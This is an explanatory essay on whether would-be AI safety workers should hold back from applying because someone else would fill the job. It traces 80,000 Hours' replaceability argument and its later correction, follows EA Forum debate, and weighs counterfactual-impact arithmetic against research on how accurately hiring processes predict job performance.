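# Should candidates hold back from AI safety jobs because someone else would fill them?

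## What is the argument for not applying, and where does it come from?

Some people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, don't apply for jobs in it because they expect someone better to apply. Suppose that Ruth, a software engineer, has spent a year of evenings reproducing published experiments on language models. A small non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour advertises for a research engineer, and Ruth meets most of the listed requirements. She would like the job, but she decides not to apply because she thinks two people she met at a conference would be quicker at the work. She believes that the non-profit will hire someone at least as good as her whether or not she applies, so her application would do nothing for AI safety, and that it would do harm if the non-profit picked her over one of those two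 people.

Her reasoning depends on replaceability, the degree to which a job's results would be the same if the runner-up held it. The runner-up is the candidate the employer would hire if you were not available, and must be a real applicant who would accept the job. Ruth's two acquaintances may not qualify, since she doesn't know whether they are looking for work.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you take an action and what would happen if you didn't. If Ruth would find forty serious faults in AI models in a year and the runner-up would find thirty-five, her taking the job adds only five. Simple replaceability is the view that her whole impact is those five, the amount by which she outperforms the runner-up. This leaves out what each of them would do that year if the other got the job.

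(Definitions in circulation are not always careful. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good, defines replaceability as the degree to which a role's impact "would vary" with the next most likely candidate in it. Taken literally, that makes the hardest person to replace the most replaceable. The example beneath it makes clear that the usual sense is meant.)

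Holding back means not applying, withdrawing, or declining an offer because someone else would fill the job. The same reasoning can lead a candidate not to apply or to decline an offer, but she has more information once she has the offer. When Ruth decides not to apply, she is guessing about applicants she has never seen, and the employer never learns that she exists. If she had applied and received an offer, the employer would already have ranked her above the others. She could ask who came second and how far behind, and if she declined, someone could observe whether the runner-up got the job or nobody did.

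### Who is hiring, and how

Ruth could face the same choice with several kinds of employer. Non-profit research groups run experiments on AI models. Policy organisations study and argue for rules. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models, and companies that build the models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, publishes separate reviews of technical safety research, AI policy and strategy research, AI policy work in the US government, and jobs at frontier AI companies. These employers want different people, so someone who would beat Ruth to a policy job may not be a rival for the engineering post.

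A hiring round usually starts with a form and a CV, and sometimes short written answers. People who pass do a work test, which is a task of a few hours that resembles the job, and then one or more interviews. Some employers add a paid trial of days or weeks before they check references and make an offer. Candidates can withdraw at any step, and at each one they know a little more about how the employer rates them.

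### The surgeon, the paramedics and the missing number

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started. Its founder, Benjamin Todd, illustrated it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and operated on many of the same patients, so her true impact is less than 100 lives. The example doesn't include a figure for her true impact, and much of the later trouble came from people who assumed it was near zero.

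80,000 Hours also made this argument in an early post, *Just what is making a difference*. The post opens with a car crash in which you shove the paramedics aside to treat your injured mother. You save her life but leave her with spinal damage that the paramedics would have prevented. The post then argues that careers people think of as ethical are very competitive, so whoever takes your place is likely to be almost as good, and unless you have special talents the difference you make is "almost zero". 80,000 Hours now labels the post out of date.

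Ruth has mixed up two different arguments, the crash and the competitive career. In the crash, you are worse than the people you displace, so your impact is negative. In the competitive career, the employer chose you, and you are probably a little better than the next candidate, so your impact is small but positive. A bystander at a crash can also push a paramedic out of the way, but Ruth can only send a form to an employer, who then decides. She does damage only if the employer decides badly.

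One early use of the argument was to excuse work in industries that might do harm. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* argued that if an ethically minded person refuses a job in investment banking, somebody else takes it, probably someone who gives far less to charity. The same post conceded that the choice between top candidates "is probably pretty random", and that the person who loses the job goes on to displace someone else from another one, starting a chain of displacements. It also promised a sequel on what happens when everyone reasons this way.

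The other use was to recommend earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The fullest statement of this argument is *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), by the philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of 80,000 Hours. MacAskill imagined Sophie, a graduate who would save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Her replacement, slightly less efficient, would save nine, so by taking the job Sophie would save only one extra life a week. Nobody would replace her as a donor, because few people in lucrative jobs give much away.

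The figure of nine out of ten was only an illustration. In his full calculation, MacAskill assumed, as a conservative guess, that half of the benefit from the charity job would happen anyway, so Sophie's work there would save five additional lives a week. He concluded that she would do forty times more good as a donor. Replaceability accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of twenty comes from her donations paying for two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective. He adds in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" in practice.

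Sophie also had another career to consider. MacAskill compared the two and concluded that she should choose the better one. Ruth uses only the half of his argument that lowers the value of the job. She has no second career to compare it with, and she goes back to the payments company.

### Second thoughts, 2012 to 2015

The people who spread the idea knew early on that the simple version was wrong. Todd's (2012) master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, contrasts a "Simple Analysis", which compares you only with your replacement, with a "Sophisticated Analysis", which follows the chain of moves that starts when your replacement has to go elsewhere.

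Two years later, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan tried to quantify one part of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* estimates how many extra jobs are created, on average, when one more person enters a line of work. In a standard model of supply and demand, the answer lies between zero and one. It is close to zero where a regulator or profession caps the number of places, as in medical schools. It is probably below a half in banking or consultancy, because workers can easily move to other industries when one more person joins and wages slip. For charities, the estimate is between a half and one, since people who want that work tend to stay in it.

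O'Keeffe-O'Donovan did not apply the model to very specialised employers. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, had said openly that it struggled to find people who met its criteria. It probably practised something like threshold hiring, where an employer hires everyone above a quality bar, however many that is, instead of filling a fixed number of posts. One more good recruit there means close to one more job. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, made the same point about the trading firm Jane Street and judged the argument's impact "extremely exaggerated" in practice. These are tentative estimates from theory, and they count jobs without measuring how well anyone does them. Still, on these estimates the surgeon is at one end of a scale, and Ruth's non-profit, with its unusual requirements, could easily be near the other. She would need to find out before she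 used the surgeon's arithmetic.

Todd corrected the record in July 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the surgeon argument was a good one, but he objected to how people applied it. Some took jobs they believed might be harmful and told themselves that the harm would happen anyway. Others concluded, as Ruth does, that they would have little impact at a high-impact non-profit because someone else would take the job.

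Both groups had overlooked the size of the reduction. Todd wrote that the argument shows only that your true impact is smaller than it looks. Even if it is half as large, half of a great deal of good or harm is still a great deal. He doubted that anyone could easily estimate the fraction. The employer might find nobody else at that salary. The top candidate might be much better than the next, as organisations' complaints about how hard it is to hire would suggest. And if you take the job, the runner-up might do useful work somewhere else. He advised either researching the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what they would do if they could not hire you, or relying on more reliable considerations: whether the organisation does high-impact work, whether the job suits you, and whether it builds skills and contacts.

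Todd then apologised that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a "misleadingly simple view", including the suggestion that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. He also apologised that it had been slow to speak up once it knew the idea was being misused, partly because he wanted to write a full analysis first and never found the time. He worried that some people had been "excessively discouraged" from jobs in high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours, and now thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea at all.

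"Retraction" is a slightly strong word for this, because Todd withdrew the near-zero claim but kept the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact. He did not say how many people had been put off, and probably could not have, since there is no record of people who never apply. He also maintained that replaceability had never played a big part in the organisation's online career guide.

### What 80,000 Hours teaches now

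The current edition of the 80,000 Hours guide still includes the idea, but in a smaller role. Its chapter *Can one person make a difference?* lists it as the fourth reason why a doctor in a rich country does less good than people expect. If you had not gone to medical school, someone else would have taken the place, so you do not add to the number of doctors, and your contribution is mainly whatever extra skill you bring. The chapter arrives at an estimate of about three lives saved over a career after also accounting for the limited effect of medicine on life expectancy, the share of the credit due to nurses and equipment, and the large number of doctors already at work.

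The same chapter later discusses David Nalin, who helped to develop oral rehydration therapy, the salt-and-sugar drink that keeps people with cholera and diarrhoea alive. Someone else would no doubt have found the treatment eventually, but if Nalin brought it forward by only five months (a guess, according to the chapter's notes), he saved about 500,000 lives. By the early post's logic he was replaceable, yet on these figures he was more than 100,000 times as useful as an ordinary doctor.

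Todd's book *80,000 Hours* came out in May 2026 as an update of the career guide that, according to Publishers Weekly, he self-published in 2016. In a 2026 EconTalk interview, he repeated the point about medical school but qualified it. He said the country would have just as many doctors without you, but "that doesn't mean you are having no impact", because the school presumably picked you as the better prospect. The argument is strongest where the number of places is fixed, as it is in medical schools. The word "replaceability" does not appear in any of the guide's chapter titles.

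80,000 Hours' article on the underlying concept, *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, still begins with the paramedics but now draws different lessons. It advises readers to look for neglected problems, and to make themselves harder to replace by using a job in a way that others would not. It adds that taking a role in which you are no better than your replacement can even be worthwhile, if that frees the replacement for something else. Ruth has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same premise.

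### The version that candidates carry around

Seven years after Todd's apology, people in effective altruism were still troubled by a harsher form of the old argument. Tee Barnett, a co-founder of Rethink Charity who coached some of them, reported in *Replaceability v. 'Contextualized Worthiness'* (Tee, 2022) that the concept of replaceability "seems to wreak havoc" on clients' judgement about whether to take a role or stay in one. They asked themselves whether anyone in the world might do the job better. Since the answer is nearly always yes, they worried that taking the job could be critically bad for the world. Barnett saw this worry wear down people who had held their posts for a long time, and suspected that it weighed most on leaders.

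This is one coach's impression, without numbers, of people who had sought out coaching, not all of them in AI safety. But it shows an important mistake. Simple replaceability compares you with the runner-up, whereas Tee's clients compared themselves with the best person they could imagine, who may not exist, may not want the job, and in most cases has not applied. The early 80,000 Hours view was that candidates would add little, but Tee's clients thought they would do damage if they took a job without being the best person for it.

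Tee proposed that people ask how well placed they are in the actual situation. They can consider where comparable people work and whether any of them would want the role. They can also ask whether the post or the organisation would exist without their own involvement, and whether a wider search would be worth the cost and delay. An insider already has trust and knowledge of how the organisation runs, which an ideal stranger would need time to build. Almost everyone is poor at judging skill from a distance, and Tee thought this especially true of leadership and generalist roles. Some jobs allow a trial period, after which you can step down if the fit is bad. People who thought it through and turned out to be wrong should forgive themselves.

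Ruth could settle some of this in an afternoon by writing to her two acquaintances and the non-profit. Tee also lists whether the employer picked the candidate out of a search, which Ruth cannot know until she has applied.

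## How strong is the case for holding back?

An EA Forum reader made the case for holding back much better than Ruth does, in a long comment on a post that gives the opposite advice, *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* by Michael and Akash (2022). The main author, Michael Aird, had sat on several hiring committees. The post argues that people who feel the need to think hard about whether to apply should usually just apply, because a first application often takes between thirty minutes and two hours and doesn't commit them to accepting a job. Michael and Akash suggested about twenty applications a year for people who are looking for work and about five for people who aren't, but admitted that both numbers were more or less made up.

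Judging by matching details, the commenter is probably Dawn Drescher, a software engineer who founded an effective altruism group in Berlin and ran two charities. The commenter counted twelve years of charity work in 2022, and Drescher counted sixteen in 2026. In May 2026, in the thread *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, Drescher also explained why applying for jobs in effective altruism had seemed wrong for twelve years, and gave nearly the same reasons as the commenter.

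### The argument

The commenter had worked on charitable projects for about twelve years, at times almost alone, without losing motivation, and had some financial security, health insurance and no plans for children. Few friends in the movement seemed as lucky. Some of them had left because of money troubles, for a few years or for good, and perhaps half of them were smarter than the commenter or better suited to the available jobs.

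If the commenter applies for a job, they will probably be rejected, which does no harm. But if they accept an offer, somebody else goes without the job, and that person probably needs the salary and the like-minded colleagues more than the commenter does. The runner-up may drift away from doing good, or go back to industry to pay the rent. In AI safety it could be worse, because a researcher who runs out of savings may take a job at a company that is making AI more capable, and so speed up the technology she wanted to make safe.

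The commenter expected little in return for this risk. Interviews are unreliable, so the employer might have picked the wrong person, who would then spend years doing the job worse than the runner-up would have. If the employer picked correctly, the winner might be only 5% better than the runner-up. The commenter could not imagine being in the top twentieth of such applicants, and would have considered any such result a fluke.

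By this argument, people should apply unless they could manage without the job, stay motivated and still do a lot of good. The commenter made an exception for work such as running operations or founding a charity, because the people who do it probably create more places for others than they take up.

Ruth compared two people's performance in one job. The commenter asks what both of them would do in either case, which is the right comparison and makes this an argument about comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a role if the group gives up less good elsewhere when she takes it than when someone else does, even if she isn't the best at it. The group may give up more by hiring someone who can do good for decades without a charity's salary than by hiring someone who would otherwise leave the field. This part of the argument is sound, but applying it requires guesses about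 other people, and those are its weakness. The commenter partly suspected this, asked other readers what was missing, and mentioned an old dread of rejection that might have biased the reasoning.

### How far ahead is the winner?

Aird replied, starting with the 5%, that the expected gap between the first and second choice is often quite large. The commenter had hired for only two roles. One round had a clear first and a clear second, and both got offers. In the other, two or three people tied for the top. The commenter's team chose the one with the strongest technical skill over two who seemed more pleasant to work with, and the commenter still had no idea whether that was right.

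Neither of them measured how the people they hired went on to perform, or could have compared them with the people they turned down. A gap in skill can also lead to a much larger gap in results. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, another EA Forum post, gives two invented examples. In the first, a fundraiser brings in $1 million where the next candidate would have brought in $800,000. In the second, a single donor gives $1 million after talking to the better fundraiser but would have given nothing after talking to the other. The same applies to research. An engineer who is 5% better at finding faults in AI models might find 5% more of them, or might find the one that everybody else missed.

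Aird conceded that unstructured interviews are poor predictors. But he thought a typical hiring process, which also includes two or three work tests, reference checks and some weight on the CV, was far more reliable than a candidate's guesswork. The commenter found this reassuring but still considered a good process only a minor protection. The accuracy of hiring can be studied, and the research matters more here than either person's impression.

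Even without that research, the commenter's two complaints weaken each other. If the leading candidates are within 5% of each other, an employer who picks the wrong one loses about 5%. If one candidate is far better than the rest, a mistake would do much more harm, but a series of work tests is also much more likely to reveal the difference. The commenter would spend years doing serious damage as the wrong hire only if the gap were wide and the employer missed it.

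The low chance of getting an offer doesn't strengthen the case for holding back either. If Ruth has a 2% chance of an offer, she has a 2% chance of doing whatever good or harm she would do by taking the job. The low chance makes the expected good or harm smaller, but it can't turn good into harm. It matters only when she weighs the expected effect against the hour or two she would spend applying and the time the employer would spend on her application.

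### What happens to the runner-up

The dispute is mainly about where the other person ends up. Aird wrote that people who narrowly miss one offer quite often get another at about the same time, and that the other job probably suits them better. Employers sometimes recommend them elsewhere. The commenter thought this helped with the worst cases but was weak in general, because most employers can do little for the people they reject. The commenter's own team tried to help in one of its two hiring rounds but, as far as the commenter knew, achieved little.

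A recruiter for the large funder Open Philanthropy, with a decade's experience of hiring rounds, gave a more encouraging account under the same post. The recruiter regularly searched the records of past applicants to fill jobs at other organisations. One unsuccessful applicant got a think tank job this way and soon moved on to an influential job in the White House. Open Philanthropy had also hired people it had previously rejected for other roles. Aird had a similar experience in his 2019 job search, when he reached the end of one hiring process but could not start soon enough. A related organisation, with some of the same people on its committee, then invited him to apply for a similar role with a later start date, which led to one of his two offers.

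These stories come from people who did well or were in a position to help. A recruiter remembers the applicant who reached the White House and is less likely to hear from the one who went back to a bank.

A more pessimistic view came out of a discussion, around 2019, of a survey of leaders of effective altruist organisations. One participant supposed that candidate A would be worth $500,000 a year to an organisation, after all costs, and candidate B $400,000. Under simple replaceability, A's application is worth $100,000, so she should apply if she would otherwise donate $50,000 a year from an ordinary job, but not if she would donate $150,000. The participant said most of the organisations had come to assume instead that B would do something worth nearly $400,000 elsewhere. On that assumption, A's application is worth almost the full $500,000 to the world, even though the employer gains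 only $100,000 by hiring her instead of B.

The participant now thought it more likely than not that B would be out of work for a long time, or would keep an ordinary job and donate modest sums. Someone hiring for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, confirmed that it was overwhelmed with strong applicants and was turning many away while growing as fast as it responsibly could. Another worry was that some people would narrowly miss out on jobs repeatedly and get discouraged. The discussion ended with the suggestion that the original, naive analysis might have been closer to the truth.

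Simple replaceability may be closer to the truth but still not very close. Suppose B has an even chance of finding work worth $400,000 and an even chance of staying in a job from which she donates $50,000. On average she produces $225,000 elsewhere, and A's application is worth $325,000, more than twice the $150,000 that A could donate. Simple replaceability gives the right answer only if the runner-up is almost certain to do very badly. The evidence that she does badly is thin, since it consists of private impressions from years ago of the junior job market across effective altruism. In AI safety today, a lot depends on how many posts employers can't fill.

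The danger that a disappointed safety researcher will build more powerful AI instead is harder to dismiss, because the harm could be much larger than the good done by the original job. But the commenter gave no estimate of how often this happens, and applied replaceability only to the safety job. A candidate who discounts her own good work because someone else would do it should discount other people's harmful work for the same reason. Someone else might have done the work at the AI company, in which case the displaced researcher adds only part of the harm. That discount would be small, though, at a company that hires every good engineer it can find.

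By 2026 Drescher had given up some of this reasoning. Drescher now found it odd to expect the runner-up to be both better at the job and quicker to abandon the cause, as the two traits don't fit together well. That is a fair reply to worries about motivation but a less convincing one to worries about money. A brilliant researcher can run out of savings too, although she is also more likely to get the next job she applies for. Drescher had also become less sure that the person who holds back would stay committed. Drescher felt a strong pull towards small acts of compassion for individuals, and might one day leave large-scale work for something like therapy.

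Drescher also had a change of mind about who the runner-up might be, because friends who hired for charities had said that some applicants lie about their qualifications. Those friends had caught the liars they knew of, but other employers may not have. Such applicants are presumably rare, and Drescher did not claim otherwise. Still, a candidate who holds back leaves the job to the runner-up, who might not be the more deserving friend she has in mind.

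### Posts that nobody else would fill

All of this assumes that someone else gets the job. Aird said that a "decent fraction" of the time, an employer hires nobody if no applicant clears a high bar, or hires an extra person if an extra person clears it. He had seen both happen. In these cases, hiring one good candidate doesn't stop the employer from hiring another, and the job may go unfilled if a good candidate doesn't apply.

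*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes other jobs that might stay empty. Some need a rare skill, such as when a government department or small charity needs a machine learning expert who will accept its salary. Others arise in an emergency, when there's no time for a normal hiring round and only one person has the security clearance. Others are badly paid, dangerous or exhausting, and people keep leaving them. Before taking a job like that, the post advises, readers should find out why nobody wants it and ask friends and family as well as fellow effective altruists.

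The commenter loved the idea of threshold hiring and called it a strong reason to apply somewhere after all, but did not fully trust it. An organisation may have the money to hire everyone who is good enough but too few managers to supervise them. It may also have a target number of hires and stop looking hard once it reaches it. It could then overlook an even better applicant, and since a hire may stay for years, that loss could outweigh the time the employer saved by searching less. So the commenter guessed that taking a job at such an employer would displace half a person, or a fifth of one, on average.

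Drescher later turned the same thought into a policy of applying mainly to places with enough money and management capacity to hire everyone above some bar. The policy also included waiting for employers to get in touch, because they would then have already decided that Drescher might be a good fit. Both precautions are sensible for someone worried about displacing a better candidate, but they leave out employers who would have welcomed an application from someone they had never heard of.

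### Working the sum

The disagreement is easier to follow with the quantities written out:

Gain from taking the job = V + p × (E − R) − A

V is the value of your work in the job, and A is the value of what you would do otherwise. R is the value of the runner-up's work in the job, and E is the value of what she would do otherwise. The probability that the employer would fill the job without you is p. The units don't matter as long as they're the same for everyone.

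The formula above is a weighted average of two cases. If the employer would otherwise have hired the runner-up (probability p), the total value is V + E with you in the job and R + A without you, so you add V + E − R − A. If the employer would otherwise have hired nobody (probability 1 − p), the runner-up does the same thing whatever you decide, so you add V − A.

Suppose your work would be worth 100 in the job and 50 elsewhere, the runner-up's would be worth 90 in the job and 40 elsewhere, and there is a 0.8 chance that the employer would fill the post without you. The gain from taking the job is 100 + 0.8 × (40 − 90) − 50, which is +10. If the runner-up would do nothing useful elsewhere, the gain is 100 + 0.8 × (0 − 90) − 50, which is −22. The table changes one or two of these inputs at a time to show which guesses matter. All the values are made up.

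| Case | p | R | E | A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 90 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Runner-up does nothing useful elsewhere | 0.8 | 90 | 0 | 50 | −22 |
| Runner-up does work that causes harm | 0.8 | 90 | −50 | 50 | −62 |
| Runner-up is only 5 behind you | 0.8 | 95 | 40 | 50 | +6 |
| Runner-up is actually 5 ahead of you | 0.8 | 105 | 40 | 50 | −2 |
| Employer is certain to fill the post | 1 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
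| Employer fills the post half the time | 0.5 | 90 | 40 | 50 | +25 |
| The same, and runner-up does nothing useful | 0.5 | 90 | 0 | 50 | +5 |
| You have better work to go to | 0.8 | 90 | 40 | 70 | −10 |

The 5% margin, which the commenter stressed, matters little. Narrowing the runner-up's deficit from 10 to 5 reduces the gain by only 4. Even if the employer chooses the wrong person, the result is close to zero as long as the two candidates are similar.

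What the runner-up does next matters far more. With everything else as in the starting case, the gain falls to zero when her work elsewhere is worth 27.5, about a third of the good she would have done in this job. The commenter's friends who "end up in dead-end industry jobs" would fall short of that, while the people in Aird's account, who had another offer, would easily exceed it.

The answer is very sensitive to guesses about whether the runner-up would end up doing harmful work. Suppose your safety job does 100 units of good, a job building more powerful AI does 500 units of harm, and the runner-up would otherwise do 40 units of good elsewhere. A chance of about 2% that she takes the harmful job is then enough to cancel the gain of 10 from your taking the safety job. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance by thinking about a stranger, so people who hold back because of this risk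 are relying on an estimate they can't make, as are people who assume the risk is zero.

Whether to take the job can also depend on how likely the employer is to find someone else. By the commenter's own estimate, taking a job at a threshold employer displaces between 0.2 and 0.5 of a person. At that rate, the gain is positive even if the runner-up would do nothing useful elsewhere. If the employer is certain to fill the post, taking it is better when your lead over the runner-up is larger in the job than outside it. In the starting case both leads are 10, so the gain is zero.

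The commenter's case is strongest in that last comparison. If the employer will certainly fill the post, someone with unusually good work to go to should probably leave it to a candidate with nowhere else to go. Ruth isn't in that position, because if she holds back she will return to the payments company, where her work does nothing in particular for AI safety. With A at zero and the other inputs as in the starting case, her taking the job is worth +60, and still +28 if the runner-up does nothing useful instead.

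### A rule with weights

In the same thread, the commenter also offered a revised rule, under which people with even an average risk of burning out or running out of money should probably just apply. People who could imagine declining a wonderful offer because they disagreed with the employer's ranking should apply a bit more freely than they otherwise would. The commenter thought declining such an offer would take unusual fortitude, particularly after twenty applications and when the job is fun and high-status.

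The revised rule for choosing between positions gives a weight of 1,000 to unusual high-impact projects that nobody else would take up for a long time. It gives 100 to roles that are relatively neglected because they need a rare mix of skills or because the organisation is new and little known. Jobs that create capacity get 10, to reduce the risk that the employer finds nobody, and everything else gets 1.

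The weights are in a reasonable order, since they roughly follow how likely the work is to go undone, but they are too far apart. In the starting case, leaving your own alternative aside, taking the job adds 60. It would add 100 if nobody else could fill the post, so the neglected job is worth less than twice as much. For a ratio of 10, the employer has to be certain to fill the ordinary post and the runner-up has to be useless elsewhere. A ratio of 100 also requires the runner-up to be within 1% of you, and a ratio of 1,000 requires her to be within 0.1%. A job with a weight of 1 might easily be the better choice if it's twice as important as the neglected one, and the rule would hide that.

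The weight for capacity has another problem. Aird pointed out that researchers can create capacity too, for example by writing up a confused topic so that newcomers can start work on it. The commenter replied that more people want those jobs than want operations jobs, which is the relevant consideration but has nothing to do with capacity. One reader commented on *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* that a lawyer who saves colleagues four working years of paperwork has a large counterfactual impact. The post's author answered that a research assistant or programmer has no counterfactual impact if someone else would have done the job equally well. Saving other people's time makes a job more valuable, but it doesn't make the person doing it harder to replace.

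### Longer chains

The formula treats the runner-up's other work as a single number, but if she gets another job, she displaces someone too. The post about coworkers with shared values gives an example of such a chain. You take a software job at Charity A, and the next-best developer goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone weaker. The weaker developer goes to Charity C and replaces somebody barely qualified.

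Suppose the four developers, of whom you are the strongest, are worth 100, 90, 80 and 70 at any of the charities. Outside them, you would be worth 50 and the weakest would be worth 40. Under simple replaceability, you add 10 in the job and 50 outside it, so you should stay out. But the three charities and the one developer left over produce 310 in total if you apply and 290 if you don't. You add 20, because each charity gets someone a little better. The runner-up gets a charity job either way. The weakest developer loses a place, so the commenter's worry about money and motivation should be about her. Chains like this need several employers who want the same skills. If there is only one employer, the runner-up is the person left over.

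An EA Forum user ran a simulation to test four ways of counting a person's impact. The first credits you with the full value of your work. The second, simple replaceability, subtracts what your direct replacement would have done. The third, the "replacement view", subtracts what the least able person with a job in the field would have done. The fourth, used as the benchmark, compares the whole world with and without your choice. The program gave people random levels of talent and put the most talented into the most productive jobs. It then picked someone with a job in each of two fields and worked out which field that person should choose under each view, repeating this 10,000 times for each scenario.

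In one scenario, both fields had equally talented people and ten people for every job, but one field was ten times larger. Following the benchmark meant choosing the larger field 49.4% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the replacement view and only 26% for simple replaceability. In a small field, the next person down tends to be further behind you, which makes you look hard to replace, but everyone below her moves up and fills most of the gap. When one field had more talented people, simple replaceability was almost exactly right, while counting the full value of your work was off by about seven percentage points.

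These percentages show how often each view chose a field overall, so two views could have the same percentages and still send many individuals to different fields. The author warned that the code might have bugs, and put only a 15% chance on the replacement view noticeably improving people's impact. The model is also of little use for judging whether to hold back, because it assumes that employers always rank candidates correctly and that people without jobs produce nothing. Under those assumptions, a person who stayed out of both fields could only lower the total. The model therefore leaves out the unreliable interviews and useful alternatives that the commenter raised.

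### When candidates want different things

Another EA Forum post drops the assumption made so far that a unit of good counts the same whoever produces it. If the runner-up cares about different problems from yours, you may value the work she goes on to do much less. The further along a chain of displacements people are, the less likely they are to share your priorities, until they're no more likely to share them than the average member of the movement. If 10% of the movement puts your cause first, work at the far end of a long chain might count for about a tenth as much to you as it would if everyone shared your priorities.

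In the starting case, the runner-up's other work was worth 40. If she leaves AI safety for a charity whose work you value at a tenth of its face value, her work there is worth 4 to you, and the gain from taking the job falls from +10 to about −19. To break even, you would need to value her new work at roughly 70% of its face value. The post concluded that people with unusual priorities should lean towards jobs that nobody else would fill, and towards earning to give, where more of the good comes directly from them. It added that the argument is strongest for organisations that serve every cause, such as those that raise money for the whole movement, because their runners-up could go on to work on any cause.

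A reader objected that a tenth is too low for the runner-up, because someone who applied for the same job as you probably shares more of your priorities than the average person. The post's author accepted this for the first step in the chain. It ought to hold for Ruth's job, since an engineer who applies to test AI models for dangerous behaviour probably cares about AI safety. It may hold less well for an office manager's job at the same non-profit. The same reader noted that donors displace each other too. If you fill most of a charity's funding gap, other donors may give to causes you care about less, so earning to give doesn't fully escape the problem.

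Taken to its limit, the reasoning has the strange implication that you could apply to the organisations whose work you value least, to push their best candidates towards the work you value most. The author noticed this and rejected it, partly because it probably wouldn't be the most effective option even if it worked, and partly because you would have to mislead the employer about why you wanted the job.

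## Can employers judge better than candidates who should get the job?

Ruth gave up on the job after guessing how she would compare with the other applicants. But her application changes who gets it only if the non-profit ranks her first. So she needs to estimate how good she would be in the job assuming the non-profit has read her answers, marked her work test, interviewed her and preferred her to everyone else, including her two acquaintances if they applied.

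She should therefore estimate V, the value of her work in the job, from the opinion of herself that an offer would justify, not her present one. R should stand for someone the employer has examined and ranked second. 80,000 Hours made this adjustment in its 2015 correction, arguing that people who accept an offer should expect to outperform whoever would have replaced them, because the employer picked them as the top candidate.

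Ruth can also get a job without being ranked first, if the people above her turn it down or if the employer hires everyone who meets a set standard. Either way, she takes nothing from the people above her.

The exception is when a rejected candidate takes up a place on the shortlist. Suppose the non-profit invites five people to do the work test, and Ruth takes the fifth place but is rejected. The applicant who came sixth never takes the test, and she might have won. But even if the test results had nothing to do with the first-round ranking, the sixth applicant would beat the other four at most about one time in five. When she would have won, the non-profit loses only as much as she would have been better than the person it hired. That is a reason for people who already know they would refuse the job to stay off the shortlist, but a very small one for someone like Ruth, who wants it.

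### How well each side judges

All of this helps Ruth only if the employer can predict, at least to some degree, who will do the job well. The usual measure of this is selection validity, the correlation between people's scores in a hiring process and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the employer does no better than drawing lots, and 1 means it ranks candidates perfectly. Standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If validity is 0.4, applicants who score one standard deviation above the average will, on average, perform 0.4 standard deviations above it.

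*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) behind the figures in a standard 1998 summary, and lowered most of those figures.

| What the employer uses | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
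| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Some of the cuts come from newer data, and others from dropping a statistical adjustment. Researchers can often check the performance only of people who got the job. If the employer hired on test scores, those people have similar scores, and the correlation between scores and performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. Earlier reviewers raised their estimates to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues objected that most of the studies had tested existing staff, whom the employer had chosen by some other method, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would. Some other specialists think Sackett and colleagues went too far in dropping the adjustment. When Sackett and colleagues applied a strong version of it to their own figures, the estimates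 rose by 0.02 on average and by 0.04 at most.

The commenter who argued for holding back was right to distrust interviews, if they meant unplanned conversations. Structured interviews, in which the employer plans the questions and scoring in advance, predict job performance about twice as well. Employers can do better still by combining methods. If we assume that scores from structured interviews and work samples correlate at 0.3, the best weighted combination of the two correlates with job performance at about 0.47.

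The experience figure should interest people who rule themselves out because others have been in the field longer. The 2022 estimate, for relevant experience before hiring, is close to zero, whereas the 1998 estimate was for time in the current job.

These figures are averages over many occupations, and none comes from AI safety. The studies often measure performance by supervisors' ratings, but a research engineer could please her supervisor for years and prevent very little harm. The researchers also couldn't find out how rejected candidates would have done in the job.

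*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) is relevant to how well Ruth can judge herself. It combines 22 meta-analyses comparing people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades and supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29. It was highest for language skills (0.63), where people get constant feedback, and lowest for nonverbal skills such as detecting lies (0.09), where people seldom find out that they were wrong. The correlation for vocational skills was 0.26. It was lower for highly complex tasks (0.20) than for simple ones (0.32), though each of these two figures comes from only two meta-analyses.

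The employer's 0.42 and the candidate's 0.26 aren't directly comparable, because Sackett and colleagues corrected their figures for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, while most of Zell and Krizan's are uncorrected. In the ten meta-analyses that gave both versions, correcting for measurement error raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35. The uncorrected figure for work samples is 0.26, the same as for people's ratings of their own vocational skills. Aird's claim that a hiring process is far more reliable than a candidate's guesswork is therefore too strong if the process is a single work test and the guess is only about the candidate's own ability.

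To know whether she should get the job, Ruth also has to judge how she compares with people she has never met, at work she has never done. The employer gives every candidate the same test. Several of the vocational meta-analyses covered employees' ratings of their own work in jobs they already held, which are easier to make than Ruth's judgment.

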